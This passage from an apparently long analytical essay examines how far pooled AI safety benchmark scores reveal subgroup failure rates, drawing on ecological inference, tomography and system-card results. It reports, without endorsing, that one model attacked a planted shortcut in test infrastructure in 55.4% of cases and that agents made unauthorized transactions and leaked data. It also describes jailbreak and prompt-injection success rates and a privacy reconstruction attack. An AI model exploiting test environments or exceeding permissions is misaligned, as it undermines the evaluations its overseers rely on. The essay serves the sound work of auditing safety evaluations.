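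Zax shows that this ambiguity is general. If each group's rate can change linearly with the mixture, there are four unknowns, but the pooled rates follow a curve with only three coefficients. A bend in the curve would at least rule out equal rates that change linearly with the mixture. A straight line, as in this example, is consistent with either constant rates or equal rates.

The reader can still limit d, as Jiang and colleagues do, because every rate must lie between 0% and 100% whatever the mixture. d must be at least −1, or the English rate would be negative in an almost entirely Portuguese suite, and at most 11, or the Portuguese rate would be negative in an almost entirely English one. If suites A and B are the same size, the Portuguese rate over both together is 11 − 0.32d, so it must lie between about 7.5% and 11.3%. Without the assumption that rates change linearly, the two totals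 allow any Portuguese rate from 0% to 12%.

Elzayn and colleagues assume only the direction of the differences. Suppose that, within each suite, the model fails at least as often in Portuguese as in English, and that neither language's prompts are easier in suite B than in suite A. The neighbourhood model and Goodman's regression then give the two ends of the possible range. Over both suites, the Portuguese failure rate is between 7.8% and 11%, the English rate is between 1% and 4.2%, and the gap is between 3.6 and 10 percentage points. Readers unwilling to assume constant rates may accept these assumptions, and the result still shows that the model fails more often in Portuguese.

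But the assumption about direction can also fail, and then even the sign of the answer may be wrong. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give an example from the 1968 US presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, counties with larger Black populations gave Wallace more votes, so a regression line would suggest that Black voters preferred Wallace. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they chose Wallace. The regression is misleading because White voters supported Wallace more strongly in the counties where more Black people lived.

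### King's method

Goodman's regression can produce impossible rates. If the model had failed 2% of suite A instead of 3%, the regression would have given an English rate of −0.33%. This can happen because the rates changed between suites, but Kuriwaki and McCartan note that it can also happen by chance, especially when the line extends well beyond the observed mixtures.

Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* introduced a method that avoids impossible rates. If you plot the English rate on one axis and the Portuguese rate on the other, each suite's pooled rate confines its pair of rates to a straight line, called a *tomography line*. The lines for suites A and B cross at 1% and 11%. With many suites or electoral precincts, the lines will not all cross at one point, so King assumed that each pair of rates comes from a common bell-shaped distribution, cut off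 at 0% and 100%. The method estimates that distribution from all the lines, then picks a likely point on each line, so every estimate agrees with the pooled rate for that suite or precinct and stays within the Duncan–Davis bounds.

King's method uses the data more efficiently than Goodman's regression and gives estimates for individual areas. But his basic model assumes that the distribution of the rates does not depend on the area's mixture, which Kuriwaki and McCartan show is the same assumption Goodman's regression needs. If suite B has harder Portuguese prompts, King's method will produce a plausible but biased answer. Wendy Tam Cho, in *If the Assumption Fits*, argues that the basic model's assumptions are often inappropriate for aggregate data, and that an extended version corrects some of the problems but is difficult to apply properly.

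### Adjusting for differences between suites

McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, replace the assumption that rates are unrelated to the mixture with a weaker one. They allow the rates to depend on the mixture if measured features of the areas, called *covariates*, account for the relationship. Among areas with the same covariates, the average rate in each group must not vary with the mixture. For a safety report, covariates might include the source of the prompts, whether they contain deliberate attacks, and which scorer judged the responses.

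Suppose the developer also publishes suite C, which is 20% English and 80% Portuguese like suite B, but uses the same ordinary prompts as suite A. If the model fails 3% of suite C, then comparing suites A and C gives a failure rate of 3% in both languages. We can conclude that the harder prompts raised the failure rate to 9% in suite B.

Adjustment is only possible if suites with similar prompts have different mixtures, a requirement called *positivity*. If every mostly Portuguese suite is difficult and every mostly English one is easy, controlling for difficulty removes the variation that the method relies on. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that each added covariate makes the central assumption more believable but leaves less variation in the mixture.

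The regression also has to let a covariate affect each group differently, which means multiplying the covariate by each group's share instead of adding it as another term. With two languages and one yes-or-no covariate, there are four rates to estimate. Four suites are just enough if they include two different mixtures for each value of the covariate, but they leave no data to test the assumption or adjust for anything else.

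### Tests with known answers

In their two papers, McCartan and Kuriwaki tested these methods on simulated data and on real records in which the true group rates are known. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 areas each, in which both the mixture and the group rates depended on three covariates. The table shows the typical error of each method and how often its 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

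| Method | Typical error without covariates (points) | Typical error with covariates (points) | Intervals containing the truth, without and with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | 5.4 | 1.4 | 31% and 86% |
| King's method | 5.1 | 1.6 | 22% and 74% |
| McCartan and Kuriwaki's method | – | 1.3 | 99% with covariates |

Controlling for the covariates mattered much more than the choice among these methods. Without covariates, the estimates were wrong and their confidence intervals were far too narrow. However, the simulation was favourable to adjustment, because the covariates accounted for all of the relationship between rates and mixtures.

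A harder test used voter registration records from 1,759 precincts in the Miami area, which show each voter's race and party. Without covariates, Goodman's regression overestimated the share of Republicans by 9 percentage points among both white and Hispanic voters and gave negative shares for Black and Asian voters. When McCartan and Kuriwaki adjusted for 16 covariates and about 30 local subdivisions, the error fell to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters, a small group, improved by more than 10 points but was still imprecise.

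One of the covariates was the share of Hispanic adults of Cuban origin. In neighbourhoods where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic voters were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. "Portuguese prompts" in a benchmark could similarly include both simple translations and carefully designed attacks, and a reader would need to know how many of each kind every suite contains.

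Adjustment helped less in North Carolina, where Kuriwaki and McCartan used records for 5.1 million voters in 2,465 precincts. The true share of registered Democrats was 54 points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan's own method, which adjusted for education, age, income, population density and distance to a city or university, reduced the error by only 6 points. Every method they tried overestimated the share of Democrats among Black voters by about 10 to 20 points.

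The main reason was that Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere. Those precincts strongly influence the regression line because they lie near the end used to estimate the rate for a fully Black precinct. A suite devoted to one subgroup would have the same influence on an estimate from safety reports, and is also the most likely to contain specialised prompts.

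Kuriwaki and McCartan also studied ticket splitting, which means voting for different parties in two contests on the same ballot. They took the true rates from anonymous ballot records covering 63 congressional districts in 2020. About 5% of major-party presidential voters chose the opposite party for the House of Representatives, and the methods tended to underestimate this share, often by 2 to 3 percentage points. In part of one Wisconsin district, the regression estimated that 9% of Biden voters and 102% of Trump voters chose the Republican House candidate. The true figure for Biden voters was 16%.

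Voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone supported their party, so the rate of ticket-splitting varied with the precinct's mixture of voters. Adding a covariate can't easily fix this, because adjusting for the relationship leaves little variation in the mixture for estimating the rates.

These results count against treating the solution of 1% and 11% as a measurement. The studies' estimates had large errors when the right covariates were missing, even with data from hundreds or thousands of areas, and a safety report may have four suites. But a developer can choose which prompts go into each suite, whereas a political scientist can't decide where people live. If the developer draws each suite's Portuguese prompts at random from the same pool, their average difficulty will differ between suites only by chance.

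### How wrong the assumption would have to be

When the true rates are unknown, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how much an unmeasured difference between areas might change the result. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapt a formula from research on cause and effect:

size of bias ≤ ρ × S × C_γ × C_α.

S is a scale factor that we can estimate from the data. C_γ measures how much of the remaining variation in the pooled rates the hidden difference would explain, and C_α measures roughly how closely that difference would follow the mixture. ρ measures how well these two effects line up and is at most 1. A hidden difference in prompt difficulty therefore distorts the estimate most if it strongly affects failures and also tracks the share of Portuguese tasks.

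Nobody can observe C_γ and C_α directly, but analysts can judge plausible values by leaving out a known covariate and calculating how much bias its omission could cause. For the Wallace vote, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that omitting the state could bias the estimated difference between white and non-white voters by nearly 100 points, so the estimate deserves little trust. In North Carolina, omitting any one covariate could cause less than 10 points of bias, so they remained confident that party registration differed greatly by race, although they knew from the records that the estimated gap was about 10 points too large.

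A reader with two suites can do a simpler version. In the example, the estimated gap between the languages disappears only if d reaches 10, which would make English prompts fail three times as often in suite B as in suite A. Someone who knows how the developer collected the prompts can judge whether that is likely.

### When the analyst can choose the questions

Ecological inference is limited to the mixtures that happen to exist. Privacy research has studied a more powerful analyst, who can ask for the total of any set of records. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, represented a database as a list of n entries, each 0 or 1. The analyst names a subset of entries, and the database returns the number of ones in it, with error added to protect privacy.

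They proved that this protection fails if the errors are too small. As *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) restates the result, on the order of n log n random subsets are enough to reconstruct nearly the whole list if the errors are small compared with √n. If a guess is wrong about k entries, a random subset contains about half of them, and the guess's total for that subset typically differs from the true total by around √k/2. When k is a sizeable fraction of n, this difference is larger than the error, so enough random subsets will rule out every guess that is wrong about many entries.

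Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, carried out such an attack on Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect personal data. They tried to learn which loans in a table of real bank loans had a particular status. They selected 73 clients and requested 3,500 totals for subsets that were close to random. Diffix added errors with a standard deviation of 4 to the answers. A linear program found the values between 0 and 1 that best fitted all the answers, and rounding these values gave the correct status for all 73 clients. The attack also worked perfectly on three larger groups, of up to 142 clients.

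In simulations with 100 records and errors of the same size, average accuracy passed 95% with 1,150 totals and 99% with 2,050. The attack doesn't assume constant rates, because a loan's status is the same in every subset that includes it. If someone could request totals for any subsets of tasks from one run of a safety evaluation, they could use the same method to find out which tasks failed.

The reader of a published report can't work out which of 100 tasks failed from four totals. Four exact totals for sets drawn from 100 tasks can take at most 101⁴ combinations of values, or about 10⁸, but there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of failed tasks. On average, more than 10²² sets of failures would therefore fit each possible report. Even with perfectly chosen subsets, it would take at least 16 exact totals to tell every set of failures apart. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine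 Learning?* (2025) likewise notes that many different databases may be compatible with a given set of published statistics.

The developer's choice of subsets is also a problem. A random subset will often include one of two tasks and leave out the other, which helps to distinguish their failure rates. Published suites usually group tasks by category, so similar tasks may count toward exactly the same totals.

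For subgroups, though, a few totals can be enough if they weight the same results differently. Suppose that a test has 900 English and 100 Portuguese tasks, and the developer publishes two averages from a single run. The model fails 2% of all tasks, and the simple average of the two languages' failure rates is 6%. Then

0.9e + 0.1p = 2%
0.5e + 0.5p = 6%,

and the solution is again 1% and 11%, which means 9 failures in English and 11 in Portuguese. Both averages use the same responses to the same prompts, so here the rates cannot change with the mixture.

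## Whether published safety reports contain the repeated measurements required

Two differently weighted averages of the same results are enough to separate English failures from Portuguese ones. Without both averages, a reader can look for extra equations in the variation between runs, as network tomography does. The reader would need the totals for every suite from many repeated runs, matched by run, to calculate their covariance, but safety reports usually give only one value for each score.

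### Averages without variation

In the example with two suites that share group 1, the number of failures in suite A has a standard deviation of about 3.3 between runs, or 1.7 percentage points of the pass rate. One published pass rate is therefore a fair estimate of the long-run average, but a reader can't estimate the variance from it. If the developer runs the suite five times and publishes only the average, the standard error falls to about 0.75 points, but the reader still can't estimate the variance without the five separate pass rates.

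Reports thus contain the averages of the totals, while tomography recovers the shapes of the groups' distributions but not their averages. Combining the two still doesn't give the labelled rates, because all ten solutions in the table have the same shapes and the same averages of the totals. The reader also needs the average for one group.

Bounds require far less: one value for each score and the sizes of the subgroups.

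### What recent reports contain

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on how they tested it and what safeguards they added. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic (2026) published summaries of the cards for its Claude 5.5 models in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cover the newer models that both companies released in November.

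The table lists seven evaluations from the September card and the October summaries. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Hidden instructions, also called prompt injections, are commands that an attacker plants in an email or web page for an AI agent to read.

| Evaluation | Tasks and repetition | Published results | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: workplace tasks | Two setups, with and without rules on asking for approval | Overall rate and rates for seven kinds of harm | Seven labelled rates |
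| OpenAI: hidden instructions | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts | Chance of success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Limits on the unlabelled distribution |
| OpenAI: known jailbreaks | Fixed set covering three areas of risk | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals | Ranges for subgroups |
| Anthropic: harmful coding requests | 61 requests, 10 runs each | One refusal rate | Total failures, and ranges for subgroups |
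| Anthropic: harmful computer tasks | 112 tasks in three areas | One refusal rate | Ranges for subgroups |
| Anthropic: hidden instructions | Up to 15 attempts | Overall rate and rates for three settings | Three labelled rates |
| Anthropic: trained attacker | 54 scenarios, 200 runs each | An upper limit on the success rate | Ranges for single scenarios |

These results are rates for whole sets or categories, not for individual tasks or separate runs.

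### Where the reports give category rates

OpenAI's workplace test is the most detailed of the seven. It places a model in realistic applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task has a safe solution. Without rules telling it when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of cases. It made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 6.8%, leaked data at 4.3% and contacted outsiders without permission at 1.7%. The rates for the other four kinds of harm were 0.0%.

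A company that plans to let the model make purchases can use the 6.8% rate for unauthorized transactions directly, without having to recover it from pooled results. When OpenAI added the approval rules, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, but the category rates show that unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks rose slightly from 4.3% to 4.5%.

The overall rates can't be used as extra equations. OpenAI reports eight of them, for four models each with and without the approval rules. If every task belonged to exactly one category and the mix of tasks never changed, a single set of mixture weights would reproduce all eight from the category rates. A linear program finds no such weights, even after allowing for rounding. One possible reason is that a task can count toward several categories.

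Anthropic's test of hidden instructions shows how much information a breakdown by type of task can add to an overall rate. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small model, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time overall. The rate was 0.2% in coding and 4.0% in tool use, but 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. If computer use made up 20% of the benchmark, its failure rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 35.5%, judging by the overall rate alone.

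The summary doesn't state the weights, but we can work backwards to them. If the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the three settings, computer use must have made up between about 15% and 29% of the benchmark. It would then account for at least half of the overall rate, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most of the remaining vulnerability was in that setting.

### Where they give a single rate

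For other tests, the reader gets only one number. In a separate post, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One type of jailbreak could have worked on Astra every time if it made up no more than 8.5% of the requests.

In the system card's set of known jailbreaks, half the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training, to test whether the model's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. A pooled refusal rate measures this only roughly. If the pooled rate is 98%, the failure rate on the unfamiliar half could be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

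Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 each of 61 harmful coding requests ten times, and the model refused 84.3% of the time. Only 514 refusals out of 610 attempts round to that percentage, so the model failed to refuse 96 times. Those failures could all have come from ten requests, nine that failed every time and one that failed six times, or every request could have failed at least once.

The ten runs are enough to tell these cases apart. If nine requests always failed and another failed on 60% of runs, every run would have nine or ten failures. If all requests had the same failure rate, the number of failures per run would have a standard deviation of 2.8, and runs with six or 13 failures would be common. Anthropic already has these repeated measurements, but they can't be recovered from the average of the ten runs.

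The 112 harmful computer tasks cover three areas: surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of them. If the areas were equal in size, the failure rate in any one could be between 0% and 52%. Anthropic can't have calculated 82.6% from one run of all 112 tasks, weighted equally and marked as pass or fail, because refusing 92 tasks gives 82.1% and refusing 93 gives 83.0%. Two runs could produce it, with 185 refusals in 224 attempts. The figure could also be an average of the three areas' rates, or leave out some of the tasks.

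A very low pooled rate can still hide a scenario with a much higher failure rate. For another test of hidden instructions, Gray Swan, an AI security company, trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. The attacker ran 200 times on each of 54 scenarios involving coding or computer use, and fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5. If half the scenarios involved coding, there would be 5,400 coding attempts, of which at most five succeeded. If all five were in the same scenario, its failure rate would be 2.5%.

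Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in Anthropic's election test, so no subgroup had any failures. But if ten of those requests concerned voter intimidation, for example, and the model answered each once, its failure rate on that topic could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks because the test used only two planted services.

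Even the bounds become nearly useless when a model card gives only the change from the previous model, as Google's card for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro does for some tests. If the pooled failure rate fell by two percentage points, the new rate could be anything from 0% to 98%.

### Results for several attempts

For the hidden-instruction test in its card, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from a Gray Swan competition. The estimated chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plots the chances for one and ten attempts. The single-attempt figure helps show how concentrated the failures are in particular scenarios. A rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% on a single attempt if every scenario carried the same risk, but to 8.5% if some scenarios always failed and the others never did.

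A determined attacker could make far more than 15 attempts. Under Singh and Singh's formula, an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts is consistent with a chance anywhere from 8.5% to 59% within 150. The rates for one and ten attempts may narrow this range.

OpenAI's card uses the same kind of measure for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe assistance in all n attacks.

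### What the error bars measure

Error bars might seem to supply the missing variation. Whether they do depends on the question that they answer. One possible question is how much the score would change if the developer repeated the same tasks. Another is how much it would change with new tasks of the same kind. For the 61 coding requests, with ten runs each, the standard errors could differ greatly:

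| What changes | If all requests have the same failure rate | If nine always fail and one fails on 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new runs of the same requests | 1.5 points | 0.25 points |
| New requests of the same kind, ten runs each | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

A reader who knew that a published standard error referred to new requests could work out the spread of failure rates from it. With n tasks and t runs of each,

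n × SE² ≈ V + (p̄(1 − p̄) − V)/t,

where SE is the standard error, p̄ is the average failure rate and V is the variance of the rates across tasks. The last term is the noise that remains after averaging t runs. A standard error of 4.6 points would give a V close to its maximum, so a few requests would have to account for most of the failures.

With one run per task, t is 1 and V cancels out of the formula. The standard error then depends only on the pooled rate and the number of tasks, which the reader may already know. An interval calculated by treating all 610 attempts as independent would be equally uninformative.

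OpenAI's card gives 95% intervals for the known jailbreaks. Anthropic's summary describes a difference between two models in the election test as "within the margin of error", but the summary doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated that margin. The difference was 0.33% of 300 legitimate requests, equivalent to one refusal. A reader can't use the intervals or the margin in the formula without knowing what they measure.

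### Repeated results that are not replicates

System cards contain several results that look like repeated measurements, but some were taken under different conditions. Anthropic runs some tests twice, once through its developer interface and once on its consumer site, where the model also receives standing instructions. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political topics, the model acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of cases without the instructions and 60.2% with them. This difference mostly reflects the effect of the instructions, so it can't be used to estimate how much results vary between runs.

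Successive system cards can include results for the same model, but OpenAI cautions against directly comparing scores from different cards. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has its own card and appears again for comparison in the card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it originally tested. It also changes its policies, graders and test sets over time.

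Even a single card can contain results from two versions of a test. Less than three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. It also corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. Anyone who treated the old and new scores as replicates would mistake the effect of the correction for random variation.

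The model can also change during testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Scores from before and after such an adjustment reflect different underlying failure rates, so they are not repeated measurements of the same rate.

### How many runs tomography would need

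Suppose that a developer did publish matched totals for the two suites. In the earlier example, the covariance of the totals is 3.84 and equals the variance of group 1's failures. A reader has to estimate it from a limited number of runs, R. If the totals are approximately normal, the standard error of the estimate is

√((Var(Y₁) × Var(Y₂) + Cov(Y₁, Y₂)²) / (R − 1)).

With variances of 11.20 and 8.59, this is about 10.5/√(R − 1). The last column of the table gives the estimate, plus or minus two standard errors, as a failure rate for group 1, assuming that all tasks in the group are alike and that the estimate is exactly right.

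| Runs | Standard error of the covariance | Range for group 1's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0% to 17% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0% to 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.8% to 6.4% |
| 445 | 0.5 | 2.9% to 5.1% |

Five runs are almost useless for this purpose. The estimated covariance would be negative about 22% of the time, although a variance can't be negative. Twenty runs are little better, because the average of nine failures in suite B already limits group 1 to a failure rate of 9%. But 20 runs can be enough to detect that failures are concentrated in a few tasks, because that requires only the variance of one pooled rate.

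Anthropic's ten runs of each coding request would give a standard error of 3.5, almost as large as the covariance. The 200 runs in the trained-attacker test would reduce it to 0.75. So some developers already repeat certain tests nearly often enough, but the calculation also needs two overlapping suites and groups that fail independently.

Larger suites would not reduce the number of runs needed. Doubling the number of tasks in every group doubles the variances and the covariance, so the error stays the same relative to the quantity we want to estimate. The number needed depends on the correlation between the totals, which is 0.39 in the example. If the shared group contributed so little that the correlation was 0.1, the same relative precision would take about 6,000 runs.

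If reports published the failures in group 1, 13 runs of its 100 tasks (1,300 responses) would determine its failure rate about as precisely as 445 runs of both suites (133,500 responses). The estimate would not depend on independence between groups or on the tasks being alike. It would also include tasks that always fail, which don't affect the covariance.

### What developers can see

A developer could reply that pooled scores don't limit its own safety work, because it knows which tasks the model failed and doesn't need to infer their failure rates from totals. Anthropic, for example, can check whether its 96 coding failures came from ten requests or all 61, and it found a weakness in computer use by breaking down its results on hidden-instruction attacks.

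Per-task failure rates can be recovered as long as the developer keeps the detailed results. Even Anthropic's complete record of the coding test may miss some risks, because a request that fails on 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row.

Outside readers such as hospitals and regulators can't look up the missing results, but for some tests they can produce their own. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, is open source, and the company offers access to its models through an API. Anyone willing to pay for the responses could run the test repeatedly. To get comparable results, they would need to grade the answers with the same Claude model Anthropic uses as a grader.

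This is harder for tests that a developer can't safely release. OpenAI builds many of its most difficult prompts from real users' conversations, and its jailbreak tests contain attacks that worked on earlier models. But publishing the number of failures in each run wouldn't reveal the conversations or the attacks.

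## Where independence and linearity fail in real benchmarks

Even if a developer published the failures from every run, readers could use them only if Y = AX described the benchmark. In this equation, each score is a weighted sum of subgroup results with known weights. Tomography also requires the subgroups to fail independently. Both conditions can hold when a developer tests one model repeatedly under fixed settings and scores every response the same way. Comparisons across models, scorers or scoring rules usually break at least one condition.

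### Repeated runs and different models

When a language model answers the same prompts again with fresh random sampling, it handles each prompt separately, so a failure on one task doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, found similar independence between repeated answers to one question. They had 15 open-weight models answer 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, about 350 times each. A model tended to repeat the same error on a question, but its random deviations from that error were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03 for two answers from the same run.

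However, some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. When the researchers ignored this, the correlation for one model rose to 0.65. Anything that changes for a whole run, such as the wording of the prompt or the version of the scorer, can make tasks fail together.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from two bias and safety benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, three times under each of four conditions. The model answered between 6% and 21% of the questions inconsistently, depending on the benchmark and the conditions, so there was random variation for tomography to use. But accuracy also changed with the conditions. Through the developer interface, the model answered 88.5% of one benchmark's questions correctly without web search and 80.6% with it. If a developer used search in half of the replicates,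 and this shifted the results of two 200-task suites by the same amount, the shift alone would give their totals a covariance of 62, compared with 3.84 from the shared group in the two-suite example.

Using different models as replicates can inflate the covariance between suites, because models differ in ability and safety training, and these differences affect many tasks at once. Public leaderboards make this mistake easy, since they list matched scores for dozens of models. Suppose that, in the two suites that share group 1, half of the models fail every task half as often as in the original example, and the others fail every task 1.5 times as often. The covariance of the totals rises from 3.84 to about 31. The number of failures in a group of 100 independent tasks can't have a variance above 25, so a reader who took the covariance for group 1's variance could tell that something was wrong.

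Smaller differences between models are more misleading. If the models' failure rates are 20% below or above the original rates, the covariance is about 8.2, and the reader would conclude that group 1 fails 9% of the time instead of 4%. That leaves almost no failures for group 3.

### Common factors across benchmarks

How strongly models' results on different tasks correlate depends on what the tasks test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated how well each of 134 models did on eight safety benchmarks, allowing for the difficulty of each item. Three common factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between models. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and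 −0.77, with a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

Using these models as replicates could bias tomography in either direction. If all three groups contain harmful requests, strict models fail less often in each group, so the covariance of the two suites overstates the variance of group 1. If group 3 contains harmless requests that look harmful, strict models fail more often on those, and the covariance can understate the variance of group 1.

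A single benchmark can also contain several factors. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench. A statistical model with three separate tendencies to refuse, one each for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, predicted held-out results better than one with a single general tendency. When each harm category had its own tendency, most pairs of categories correlated at between about 0.65 and 0.85. Copyright correlated less strongly with the rest, at 0.34 to 0.64, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the AI model has memorised it.

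Capability benchmarks overlap even more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), however, did not find convincing evidence of a common factor among agent-safety benchmarks. That analysis had only 18 models, so it could have missed a real factor, but its result is a reason not to assume that every set of benchmarks has one.

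These correlations make tomography less reliable when models serve as replicates. They don't affect the bounds, which apply to each model's scores separately and don't require independence. Readers can also still compare suites with different mixtures if all the scores come from the same model.

Estimates of the unlabelled distribution based on how much the pooled rate varies are distorted when some runs are worse overall. Counts of how often each task failed are more robust because each attempt at a task comes from a different run, so bad runs make the counts noisier but don't change their expected values.

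Attempts by several models cannot replace repeated attempts by one, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models' average errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, even after removing a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. A task that five models fail may therefore be hard for models in general, and we can't tell from the five results how often any one of them fails it.

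### Tomography when groups fail together

Singhal and Michailidis allow correlated pairs of flows. *Network Tomography on Correlated Links* (Ghita, Argyraki and Thiran, 2010) allows larger sets of correlated links, and the analyst also has to know these sets in advance. Links in the same set may be correlated to any degree, but different sets must be independent.

Ghita and colleagues record only whether each path is congested, and assume that a path is congested exactly when at least one of its links is. The benchmark equivalent is to record only whether a suite had any failures in a replicate. A suite has a failure exactly when at least one of its groups does. Ghita and colleagues prove that every link's probability of congestion is identifiable if no two different combinations of links, each taken from within one set, affect exactly the same paths.

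One of their counterexamples has the same layout as the two suites. If groups 2 and 3 may be correlated, failures in both suite A and suite B could come from group 1 or from groups 2 and 3 together, and we can't tell from the data which happened. Adding a third suite, C, which contains group 3 and a new group 4, makes it possible to tell. Whenever suites A and B have failures and suite C has none, group 3 can't have failed, so group 1 must have.

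This method recovers actual probabilities, without an unknown shift, because replicates with no failures provide a fixed reference point. But such replicates must be reasonably common, and in the original example they almost never occur. The method also can't fix the problem with using models as replicates, which is that a common factor may correlate all the groups with each other. If it does, all the groups belong to one set, and group 1 alone affects the same suites as groups 1 and 2 together, which violates the condition.

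### Mistakes by the scorer

The equations so far have treated a reported failure as a real one. But a scorer can raise a *false alarm*, by marking a safe response as a failure, or *miss* a real failure. If p is the true failure rate, f is the share of safe responses that trigger a false alarm and m is the share of failures that the scorer misses, the reported rate is

r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p.

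If the true failure rate is 2%, the false alarm rate is 3% and the miss rate is 20%, the reported failure rate is 4.5%. Real failures contribute 1.6 percentage points of this, so nearly two-thirds of the reported failures are false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a sample that people have labelled, then solving the equation for the true rate:

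p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

For a pooled score, f and m can differ between subgroups, and the equation becomes

y = Σ w_k f_k + Σ w_k(1 − m_k − f_k) p_k.

The mixture weights w_k alone don't determine the coefficients of the true failure rates or the constant that false alarms add.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scorers to the same responses from two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and counted 48 failures, a rate of 4.6%. The table compares four of the scorers with those labels.

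| Scorer | Failures missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed 73% of the hand-labelled failures, but its estimate of the failure rate was within one percentage point of the hand-labelled rate because its false alarms roughly offset the misses. An accurate pooled rate doesn't show that the scorer found the right failures. The hand labels came from only one person, so some of these mistakes may be differences of opinion about what counts as harmful.

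The mistakes clustered in particular subgroups. On one of the models, 14 of the 16 failures that the HarmBench classifier missed were responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation's false alarms on that model were mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. Even a reader who correctly worked out the reported rate for each subgroup would underestimate the misinformation failure rate using the HarmBench classifier's results and overestimate the weapons failure rate using OpenAI Moderation's.

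A judge's error rates can also depend on the model being tested. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − m − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting for the judge's mistakes means dividing by this number, so at 0.09 any error in the reported rate is multiplied by about 11. Using one correction for both models can reverse their ranking, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

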